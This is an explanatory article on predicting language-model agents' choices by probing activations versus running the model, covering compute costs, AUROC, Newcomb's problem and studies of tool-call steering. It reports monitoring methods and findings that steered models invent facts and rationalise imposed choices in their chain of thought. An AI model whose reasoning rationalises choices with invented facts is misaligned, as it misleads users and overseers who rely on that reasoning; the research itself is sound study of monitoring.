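# Predicting an AI Agent's Choice: Reading Its Activations Versus Running the Whole Model

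## How a probe and a full run each predict a model's choice

A language model is a neural network that continues text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on some of the text it produces, for example by searching the web, running a command or sending a message. People who operate an agent may want to predict what it will choose, and they can do so in two ways. They can use a small classifier, called a probe, to infer the choice from the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes its input. Or they can run the complete model on the same input and see what it does.

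Philosophers have long argued over Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor places money according to its forecast of someone's decision. They have mostly not specified how the predictor makes its forecast. For a language model, we can say exactly what the method is, how much computation it takes and how often it is right.

### From a prompt to a choice

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" before replacing each piece with an identifying number. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a feed-forward step then processes each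 vector separately. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features after attention adds information from the word "baseball" earlier in the text.

A layer adds to the vector it receives. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) writes the update as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and block_ℓ is whatever layer ℓ computes from its input. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, there are 32 layers and the residual stream at each token position consists of 4,096 numbers. Attention looks only backwards, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt, and the next token comes from there. An output head converts the final vector at that position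 into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Up to this point nothing random has happened. The same weights and the same prompt give the same probabilities, apart from small differences in computer arithmetic. Chance usually enters at the next step, when the software draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the one after. (An operator can remove the chance by always taking the most probable token.)

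Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought, a passage of working, before they answer or act. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether such models would call a tool, meaning outside software such as a weather service, or reply without one. The average chain of thought ranged from about 160 to about 1,060 tokens across the groups of examples they compared. The choice therefore comes after hundreds of random draws, any of which might in principle have changed the course of the reasoning.

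### What a probe computes

The simplest probe is linear. It takes one residual-stream vector x, from one layer and one token position, and returns

p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a single number. The product w·x measures how far x extends along the direction w, and the logistic sigmoid σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this formula to test whether a model has settled on an answer to a multiple-choice question before it prints the letter.

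To find w and b, researchers need examples with known outcomes, and for a model's choices the outcomes come from completed runs. Esakkiraja and colleagues let each model work through a set of requests to the end and recorded whether it called a tool. They then took the residual stream at nine positions in each record, starting just before the first reasoning token. Training adjusts the weights to make the average cross-entropy loss small:

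−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

with n the number of examples and y equal to 1 for a run that ended in a tool call and 0 for one that did not. The loss punishes confident mistakes: a probe that gives a tool call a probability of 0.99 when one follows incurs a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs 4.6. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on large weights, a common guard against fitting accidents of the training data. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

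Since the best layer and position are unknown beforehand, Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of position and sampled layer. They scored each combination by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing.

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network's internal states contain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016 and describes how it was later turned into a safety monitor that needs little compute. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the choice, but not whether the model uses that information in choosing. Researchers test for this separately by steering, in which they add a vector to the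 activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

Another technique, the logit lens, reads intermediate layers without any training. It applies the model's own output head to a middle layer, which is possible because the residual stream has the same length at every layer. The result is a guess at the next token, which is seldom useful for predicting a choice several hundred tokens ahead, so work on choices relies on trained probes.

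### How to score one

Most of this literature reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification*, a course page, describes it as the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right at a fixed threshold. A classifier can score higher on AUROC than on accuracy, or the reverse. For example, if a probe scores two runs that ended in a tool call at 0.9 and 0.4, and two that did not at 0.3 and 0.2, its AUROC is 1 because both tool calls rank above both of the others. With the threshold at 0.5, however, the probe misclassifies the tool call it scored at 0.4, so its accuracy is 75%. Conversely, if an agent calls a tool in 90% of cases, a classifier that always answers "tool" is 90% accurate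 but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Real probes show the same gap. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained linear probes on GPT-2, a small, old model, to separate toxic from harmless comments. The labels describe the input rather than a choice, but the formula and scoring are the same. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.854 and an accuracy of 0.783 on a test set in which half the comments were toxic. A threshold's false alarm rate can also change from one dataset to another. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested probes for harmful responses, one of which reached an AUROC of 0.982. Its threshold was set to flag 5% of safe responses, but it flagged 19% of them in the test data.

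An AUROC of 0.95 does not mean the predictor is right 95% of the time. This matters to anyone who has to act on a forecast, because acting requires choosing a threshold.

### Three arrangements

A model produces activations only when someone runs it, so reading the activations also requires running the model. Separating three arrangements makes the comparison clearer.

In a live reading, the predictor reads the agent's activations as the agent runs, without a second copy of the model. This requires white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's internals, on the machine serving the agent while it runs. Khatri's software attaches probes to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM processes many users' requests in a single batch and changes which requests are in the batch at every step, so the software has to work out each time which row of activations belongs to which request.

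In a partial run, the predictor feeds the agent's input to a copy of the model, stops at some layer or token and applies a probe to the activations there. The predictor can do this on a different machine before the agent starts. It needs the weights and the agent's complete input, including any hidden instructions, tool descriptions and earlier conversation. If it stops at the end of the prompt, it needs no random draws because the model has not sampled anything yet.

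In a full run, the copy continues until it has chosen. The predictor needs no probe or training examples, and it doesn't need the weights either if it can send the same input to a service that runs the same model. An exact replay repeats the agent's random draws and arithmetic, so it ends in the same choice, while an independent rerun uses fresh draws and may not. If the agent acts in several steps, the copy also needs an environment that responds as the agent's will, with the same search results, files and replies from other people.

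| What the predictor needs | Live reading | Partial run | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No second copy | A copy | A copy, or a service that runs the model |
| The agent's full input | Already in the agent's run | Yes | Yes |
| Live access to the agent's activations | Yes | No | No |
| A trained probe | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent's random draws | No | Not if it stops at the end of the prompt | Only for an exact replay |
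| A copy of the environment | No | Only for steps before the stopping point | Yes, if the agent acts in several steps |

A partial run is a truncated simulation, in which the copy performs the same operations as the agent on the same prompt, in the same order, and then stops. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so later tokens cannot change its activations, and a full run would compute the same vector at the end of the prompt before producing a choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues relied on this property when they took the activations for their probes from a pass over the finished text, including both prompt and continuation, and treated the vector at each position as the one the model had computed when it first reached that position. A predictor who probes a copy is therefore still running the model, but only partway, and using a classifier to predict the result of the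 rest.

The reliability of a probe's prediction depends on earlier examples. Khatri warns that a probe's error rates hold only for data like those used to evaluate it, and that a new version of the model or a new style of prompt can make them worse. A full run does not depend on earlier examples. It errs when its input, environment or random draws differ from the agent's.

### What each arrangement costs

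A common rule of thumb is that processing one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters, the weights used in the calculation. As Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, each active weight contributes one multiplication and one addition. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N is smaller than the total number of weights. The rule leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with one another.

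Take a model with 4 billion active parameters in 36 layers, a prompt of 500 tokens and a run that generates 1,500 more. The full run processes 2,000 tokens at 8 billion operations each, 16 trillion in all. A partial run that stops at layer 20 processes the 500 prompt tokens through 20/36 of the network and needs about 2.2 trillion. With P prompt tokens, G generated tokens and a probe at layer ℓ of L, the ratio is

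(ℓ/L) × P/(P + G) = (20/36) × (500/2,000) ≈ 14%

The size of the model cancels out of the ratio. If the agent reasons longer and generates 20,000 tokens, the ratio falls to about 1.4%. Most of the reduction in compute comes from skipping the generation. A copy that went through all 36 layers but stopped at the end of the prompt would use only 25% of the compute of the shorter full run and 2.4% of that of the longer one.

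Leaving out attention changes these figures little. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, attention between tokens takes more compute than the rest of the model only when the text is longer than about eight times the length of the residual-stream vector, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a vector of 8,000 numbers. Since attention takes up a larger share of the compute on long texts, counting it would further reduce the partial run's compute relative to the full run's.

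The gap is wider in waiting time than in operations. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it must generate new tokens one at a time, and the hardware has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. Epoch AI's idealised estimate is that Kimi K2.6, a large open model, running on a rack of 72 chips for one user, takes about 1 millisecond to process a prompt of 8,000 tokens and about 870 milliseconds to generate 1,000 tokens.

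However, each of the probe's training examples requires a full run of the model. When2Call, one of the two benchmarks that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, contains 3,652 multiple-choice examples. Someone who wants a single forecast would do better to run the model to the end once, but a probe is worthwhile for an operator who wants a forecast for every request.

Live reading takes the least extra computation, because the agent's own run already produces the activations. Applying a linear probe to a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 operations, while generating the token takes billions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured the delay from capturing one layer's activations in an agent built on a model with 7 billion parameters. It found no measurable delay with one request at a time and a delay of 0.067% with eight, not counting the probe. Khatri timed the probes too,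 using GPT-2 on a laptop processor. Eight small neural-network probes, each larger than a linear one, added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of the time the model took to produce it. The share could be higher on faster hardware, for which Khatri gives no figure.

Guan and colleagues compared a probe with a separate model that reads the text of the response. The separate model needed about 760,000 times as many additional operations as the probe. They note that the probe has this advantage only when it reads activations as the original model runs, because a predictor who must first run the text through another model to obtain activations also has to do that computation.

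### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states it in a form that allows for a fallible predictor. A participant faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both. Beforehand, a predictor examined the participant and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the participant would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the participant would take both. The contents are now fixed. The participant knows all of this, including how reliable the predictor is, but not which forecast it made.

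The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so mostly leave with $1 million, while people who take both mostly leave with $1,000, because the predictor is usually right. The argument for taking both is that the $1 million is already either in the opaque box or not, and in either case the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

Two general theories of rational choice stand behind these arguments. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome, and so it calculates with the probability of each outcome given the act. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast is right given the choice made, and assume that it is the same for both choices. The expected amounts are

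one box: R × 1,000,000

both boxes: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, so R > 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. Taking a box has no effect on what the predictor put there earlier, so the probability q that the opaque box is full must be the same in both calculations. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore always worth $1,000 more, regardless of the predictor's accuracy. The two theories recommend different choices whenever R exceeds 0.5005, and philosophers have not settled which is right.

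The threshold is low because the small prize is a tiny fraction of the large one. It equals one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so if the large prize were only ten times the small one, R would have to exceed 0.55. Nozick thought the puzzle needed a predictor who was almost certain to be correct, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts this and expects many people would still take one.

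A probe will seldom be equally accurate for both choices. If it is right about one-boxers with probability R₁ and about two-boxers with probability R₂, the same calculation gives R₁ + R₂ > 1.001 as the condition for EDT to recommend one box. These two rates depend on the threshold, so an AUROC cannot be used as R. But an AUROC above 0.501 guarantees that some threshold meets the condition, because if R₁ + R₂ were at most 1.001 at every threshold, the AUROC could not exceed 0.501. A probe that separated one-boxers from two-boxers only as well as Khatri's separated toxic comments from harmless ones, with 78.3% accuracy on a balanced set, would easily meet the condition. At R = 0.783, EDT values taking one box at $783,000 and taking both at $218,000.

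All this assumes that the participant knows nothing that reveals the prediction. Neal states this condition explicitly and gives an example where it fails. A philosophy student learns that the predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy student, and she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and she learns nothing more about it from her own choice. An agent that could see the probe's output before choosing would likewise know what the box held, and EDT would then recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does.

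## Tool calls predicted before the model starts to reason

Esakkiraja and colleagues asked whether a reasoning model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it writes any chain of thought, can be used to predict whether it will call a tool. If they can, running the model on the prompt alone is enough for a forecast.

### The choice and the benchmarks

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open-weight reasoning models with about 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each example in the When2Call benchmark contains a user's request and a list of tool descriptions, which may be empty. The correct response is a tool call in about 57% of examples, a direct answer in 12%, a request for missing information in 14% and an explanation that the available tools cannot help in 17%. The researchers grouped the last three together as "no tool".

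For a second test, they combined two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). One has simple requests that a listed tool can handle, and the other has requests that no listed tool fits.

The probes were meant to predict what the model did, whether or not that was the correct choice. If a model called a weather service when it should have asked for a location, that example counted as a tool call. The cross-validated probes covered roughly every fourth layer and nine token positions, from the end of the prompt to the first token after the reasoning.

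### Accuracy before and during the reasoning

At the end of the prompt, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The strongest probes were in the middle and later layers. The AUROC fell noticeably about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. Where the activations are read could also explain it. Every prompt ends with the same formatting tokens, but a point 5% of the way into the reasoning falls on a different word in each example, and the activations there also carry information about that word. The recovery is less surprising, because by the end of its reasoning the model has often written what it will do next. One chain of thought, for example, ends with a plan to call the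 weather function.

In more than 80% of examples, the probe predicted the same choice at the end of the prompt as at the end of the reasoning. The later prediction almost always matched the model's actual choice, so the early one must have been right in a similar share of cases. This figure is less impressive than the AUROC but more useful to a forecaster. On When2Call, always guessing "tool" would be right about 57% of the time if the model always responded correctly.

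An appendix covers GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at medium and high reasoning effort. Its choices were also highly predictable at the end of the prompt, with the same dip afterwards, but its early and late readings agreed less often than those of the other two models.

### Changing the choice by steering

To test whether these activations influence the choice or only accompany it, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over examples that ended in a tool call, did the same for examples that did not, and subtracted:

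v = μ_tool − μ_no tool

They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations h at the same layer while the model ran:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, this would move the average "no tool" activation to the average "tool" activation. The researchers used values of 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger and they used 10, 20 and 30. A positive α should add tool calls and a negative one should remove them. They tested each direction on 100 examples that had ended in the opposite choice without steering. They had not used any of these examples to train the probe or calculate v.

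| Model and benchmark | Calls removed, weakest steering | Calls removed, strongest | Calls added, weakest | Calls added, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10% | 49% | 16% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6% | 26% | 11% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10% | 11% | 3% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9% | 58% | 29% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector for the distinction between true and false statements in a logic benchmark. Its activations were of similar size, but it flipped no choices in any model or benchmark. The flips in the table therefore depend on the vector's direction, not only on the size of the disturbance.

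This is good evidence that the direction can influence tool calls, but weaker evidence that the model has made its choice by the end of the prompt. The researchers added the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its response. The vector could therefore have changed the choice when the model finished reasoning and began to act, even if the activations at the end of the prompt had no lasting effect.

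Only Qwen3-4B allowed reasoning to be switched off, and its results support the same conclusion. On When2Call, the strongest steering added calls in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off, and removed them in 49% and 18%. This difference is hard to explain if the prompt had already settled the choice. A vector that keeps influencing the model while it reasons would produce it. The vectors were also very large. Even at four times the natural difference between the two averages, steering flipped at most 16% of choices.

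Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, ran a tighter test on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, so that the first token of the response shows whether the model is calling a tool. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which one verb led to a tool call and the other to a text reply. They calculated the average difference in activations at layer 24 from these pairs, as Esakkiraja and colleagues had done, but added it only once, at the last position of the prompt, without rescaling it. On held-out pairs, adding this vector turned every text reply into a tool call, and subtracting it removed every call.

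The vector also changed the model's choices in long conversations from a customer-service benchmark, where the model had 16 to 43 tools. Adding the vector made the model call a tool at 70% of the points where it would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed the choice in at most 1.5% of cases.

In this experiment, the activation at the end of the prompt causes the choice, but the choice is the next token. The effect of steering early may not last through a longer text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered models towards declining questions that they would otherwise have answered wrongly. On Qwen3-1.7B, a single intervention could make every response open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to refuse, and the rest went back to answering. Kazei got the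 same proportion by inserting the opening words without changing the activations. For reasoning models, the missing experiment is to steer only at the end of the prompt and then let the model reason undisturbed.

### What the steered models wrote

In one When2Call example, a user asks to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it cannot play music. With steering at α = 12, the model again writes in its chain of thought that the tool only adjusts volume, but then concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100 and makes that call.

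Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each steered response with the original and assign it to one of six categories. Across both steered models and both benchmarks, the judges agreed on the category for 161 cases in which steering had added a tool call. In 108 cases, the steered response relied on invented facts, parameter values or user intentions. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. The researchers conclude that the chain of thought often rationalises a choice that steering imposed.

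The task itself accounts for some of this invention. When no tool fits or a required detail is missing, a model can hardly call a tool without making something up or ignoring a constraint. Removing a call requires no such invention, and the judges found invented support in only 4 of the 88 cases in which they agreed that steering had removed a call. In most of the others, the model hedged at length, wavered between the two actions or argued fluently for not calling. For example, when one user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model reasoned that it should not search because the user had not named the state. The judges also did not assess the responses blind, since they knew which one had been steered and in which direction.

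Steering often lengthened the reasoning. When steering added a call for Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the average chain of thought grew from 420 to 735 tokens. Longer reasoning did not always change the choice. For one weather request, the model wrote more than three times as much as before, much of it about whether the tool accepted states or only cities, and then made the same call.

### Whether the text of the prompt would do as well

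A classifier that reads only the text, without white-box access, could predict many of the model's choices about whether to call a tool, because a sensible model will mostly call one when it fits the request. Half of the BFCL examples include a suitable tool and half do not, and anyone can tell which by comparing the request with the tool descriptions. Some When2Call examples list no tools at all. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not train a text-only classifier, so their AUROCs show that the choice is predictable before the reasoning starts, but not how much reading the activations helps.

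The model computes the activations at the end of the prompt from the text and its fixed weights, so in principle they contain no information that the text lacks. A probe benefits from the processing that the model has already done. For prediction, the relevant comparison is between the probe and a low-compute classifier that has to extract the same information from the words.

Knowing whether a model needs a tool is not enough to predict whether it will call one, because its tool calls often don't match its needs. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Across four models, tool calls did not match this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. Probes could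 often detect from activations both whether the model needed a tool and whether it would call one, but in the late layers the probe directions for need and for the call were nearly perpendicular.

For the same reason, a probe that predicts whether a model needs a tool is a poor way to predict whether it will call one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether six models needed a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Yet one of those models, Llama-3.3-70B, made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve without tools. A text classifier trained on a model's past calls might learn its habit of making unnecessary calls, so these mismatches between need and use do not show whether predicting calls requires activations.

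Several studies have made the comparison directly, with mixed results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, predicted which of several tools a request needed. They averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool, then matched a new request to the nearest average. A sentence encoder, a separate network that turns text into a vector, did about as well from the request alone. On a harder set with ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, while predictions from the activations of three models were right between 43% and 77% of the time.

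The researchers then devised a test that a predictor could not pass using the request alone. Changing the order of the tool list sometimes changes which tool a model picks, even when the request and the tools stay the same. In those cases, a predictor that ignores the order will name each of the model's two answers equally often. Predictions from Gemma 3 4B's final-layer activations matched the model's answer under the current order 172 times and its answer under the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. Only Gemma gave clear evidence that the predictions tracked the model's own choice and not just the meaning of the request.

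Kazei measured how much activations help predict a different choice, whether a model will refuse a question or answer it wrongly. The study gave three small models 784 factual questions and trained probes on the activations just before the first token of each response. It compared the probes with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points more accurate, which is within the variation between test sets, although a probe for refusals outperformed text features by 18 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

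The Qwen3-1.7B result shows why an AUROC needs a comparison. The probe's AUROC was 0.944, close to those in the tool-call study, but much of that performance could be achieved from the question alone. The model refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mention a year. Using the activations improved predictions of whether the same model would answer correctly by at most about 3 points, which is no more than noise.

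A predictor without access to the model's activations may also have more information than the prompt, such as the model's output probabilities. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which physics questions would expose a model's sensitivity to misleading shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a word-based classifier, but only 0.033 higher (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141) than that of a predictor based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its output probabilities. Someone who can see those probabilities might therefore predict about as well as someone who can see the activations.

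### Preferences between tasks

The case for reading activations is stronger when a model's preferences change with the role it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which one each model chose to complete. They used many such choices to score how strongly each model favoured each task, then trained a linear probe to predict this score from the activations at the end of the task's description.

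On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers tested on a topic left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a text-only predictor on the output of a sentence encoder with 8 billion parameters, which is a much stronger baseline than a word count. Both probes beat this predictor, and by a wider margin on the topics left out of training.

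They then told Gemma to play an evil character. When Gemma was the default assistant, the probe on its activations scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average. When Gemma played the evil character, the same probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 higher. The text-only predictor read the same conversations, including the instruction, but still scored harmful tasks lower, by 1.01 instead of 3.23. Its gap did reverse under some other instructions, so it could respond to changes of role.

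To steer the models' choices, the researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. In Gemma, changing the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical length of an activation raised the share of choices for the steered task from about 1% to 99%, and a random direction had no effect. The same methods produced no comparable change in Qwen, even though its choices were more predictable than Gemma's. A probe can predict a choice from a direction that varies with it but does not control it.

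### When the choice depends on the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a much weaker signal before the reasoning. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It can run with or without a chain of thought. With reasoning enabled, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a text-only classifier, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, but Mendi and Bent caution that it may simply recover what the model has just written.

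They also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately. For this version, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier. Activations therefore predicted the decision much better than the text did when the model was about to act, but hardly any better when it still had reasoning to do. Since Qwen3-8B is a close relative of the Qwen3-4B model in the tool-call study, the difference between the two studies probably comes more from the task than from the type of model. The prompt often makes it obvious whether a listed tool suits a request, but the model may need to reason about whether a conversation would benefit from an interruption.

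*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a workshop paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, also reports results that vary between tasks. It tested five instruction-following models with no special training in reasoning. Each model worked through questions with two possible answers, and a probe read its activations just before the chain of thought. The AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour. It ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 for sports and from 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction.

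Logical deduction was also the task on which reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4% of those questions correctly without a chain of thought and 89.6% with one, while its accuracy on anachronisms barely changed. If a model can answer without reasoning, it is unsurprising that the answer can be found in its activations before it starts to reason. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis changed no more than a fifth of the answers.

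Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso also steered the models, and their conference abstract for *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that over 50% of answers flipped. That figure means little alone, because a model disrupted so badly that it guesses will flip about half its answers to two-option questions. The flip rate for random vectors of the same length leveled off at around half, and the probe's direction flipped more. But the researchers added that direction at every token after the prompt, including the final answer, so their results also leave open whether it changed an early commitment or the choice of the last few words. In a separate test on one reasoning model, they had some success reading the answer early but little success changing it.

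Low scores before reasoning may partly reflect the simplicity of the probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before the response to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a problem at high reasoning effort. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, and a small neural network given the same activations reached 0.76.

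## Answers and forecasts predicted part-way through reasoning

When a model's choice is hard to predict at the end of the prompt, a predictor can let a copy of the model reason for a while and then try again. Every extra token takes more compute, so the partial run saves more when the prediction becomes reliable early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early this happens in two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B.

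The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions that tend to need several steps of reasoning. The researchers tried to predict each model's final answer, whether or not it was correct.

### Three ways to predict the answer early

An attention probe combines the activations of all the tokens so far. It has a learned vector q and an ordinary linear classifier. Given activations x_1, …, x_n from one layer, the simplest version computes

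z = Σ a_i x_i, with a_i = exp(q·x_i) / Σ_j exp(q·x_j)

and passes z to the classifier, which gives a probability for each option. The factors a_i add up to 1, so z is a weighted average in which the tokens whose activations align best with q count most. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer on text cut off at random points, so that it would work at any length.

Forced answering interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. The researchers inserted a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of the answer, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters. This method needs no training examples or access to activations, but it requires inserting text into the model's output.

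A monitor is a separate language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads the reasoning so far and infers which option the first model favours. It needs only the text. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself, and to answer "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

All three methods need the model's reasoning up to the point of prediction. In the earlier example of 500 prompt tokens and 1,500 generated tokens, a copy that stops after a quarter of its reasoning has processed 875 of the 2,000 tokens and used about 44% of the compute of a full run. The attention probe then adds almost no compute, forced answering adds a few tokens, and the monitor adds a run of a second model over the text. In a live reading, these additions are the only extra compute, so the attention probe needs by far the least. Forced answering is closer to a full run, since the model itself produces the answer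 and only part of its reasoning is missing. The monitor doesn't run the first model, so it can predict only from the text.

### Why one token is not enough

On MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions for each question and then over questions. The best linear probe, which used one token's activation at a time, reached 31.85%, compared with 25% for guessing.

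Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each position, and those at the end of the prompt predicted tool calls well. Boppana and colleagues needed one linear probe to work anywhere in a long text. An activation in the middle of a sentence carries what the model needs to continue that sentence but may hold little about the final answer, so the answer can be easy to read at one fixed position and hard at most others. An attention probe can draw on whichever earlier tokens hold information about the answer, including those at the end of the prompt.

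*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, a 2025 study, trained linear probes to predict which option a model would pick, and their accuracy often exceeded 90%. The multiple-choice format therefore doesn't explain why Boppana and colleagues' linear probe did no better than guessing. Their training settings may have widened the gap between the linear and attention probes, because they tuned the settings on attention probes and reused them for the linear one. Such settings can matter a great deal. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the attention probe also did no better than guessing.

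*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports a side experiment with an attention probe that could see only 64 tokens at a time. The model had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final letter with 29.4% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. On the same model, the best probe of Boppana and colleagues, which could use all the text so far, averaged 64% over the whole response. An average over the whole response is not strictly comparable with a figure from a single point, but the gap suggests that early predictions depend on the probe being able to see the prompt.

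### The final answer and the next option mentioned

A probe used part-way through reasoning can also detect the option a model is about to mention instead of the one it will finally choose. Models often discuss several options in turn, and just before a model names one, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. Han and colleagues tested this with artificial puzzles that had several candidate answers. Using the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate named and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was 96.6% accurate (chance was 23.4%) and the second was 22.1% accurate (chance was 18.6%). Treating the next candidate as the model's choice would have been wrong every time, because the researchers had selected positions where the two differed.

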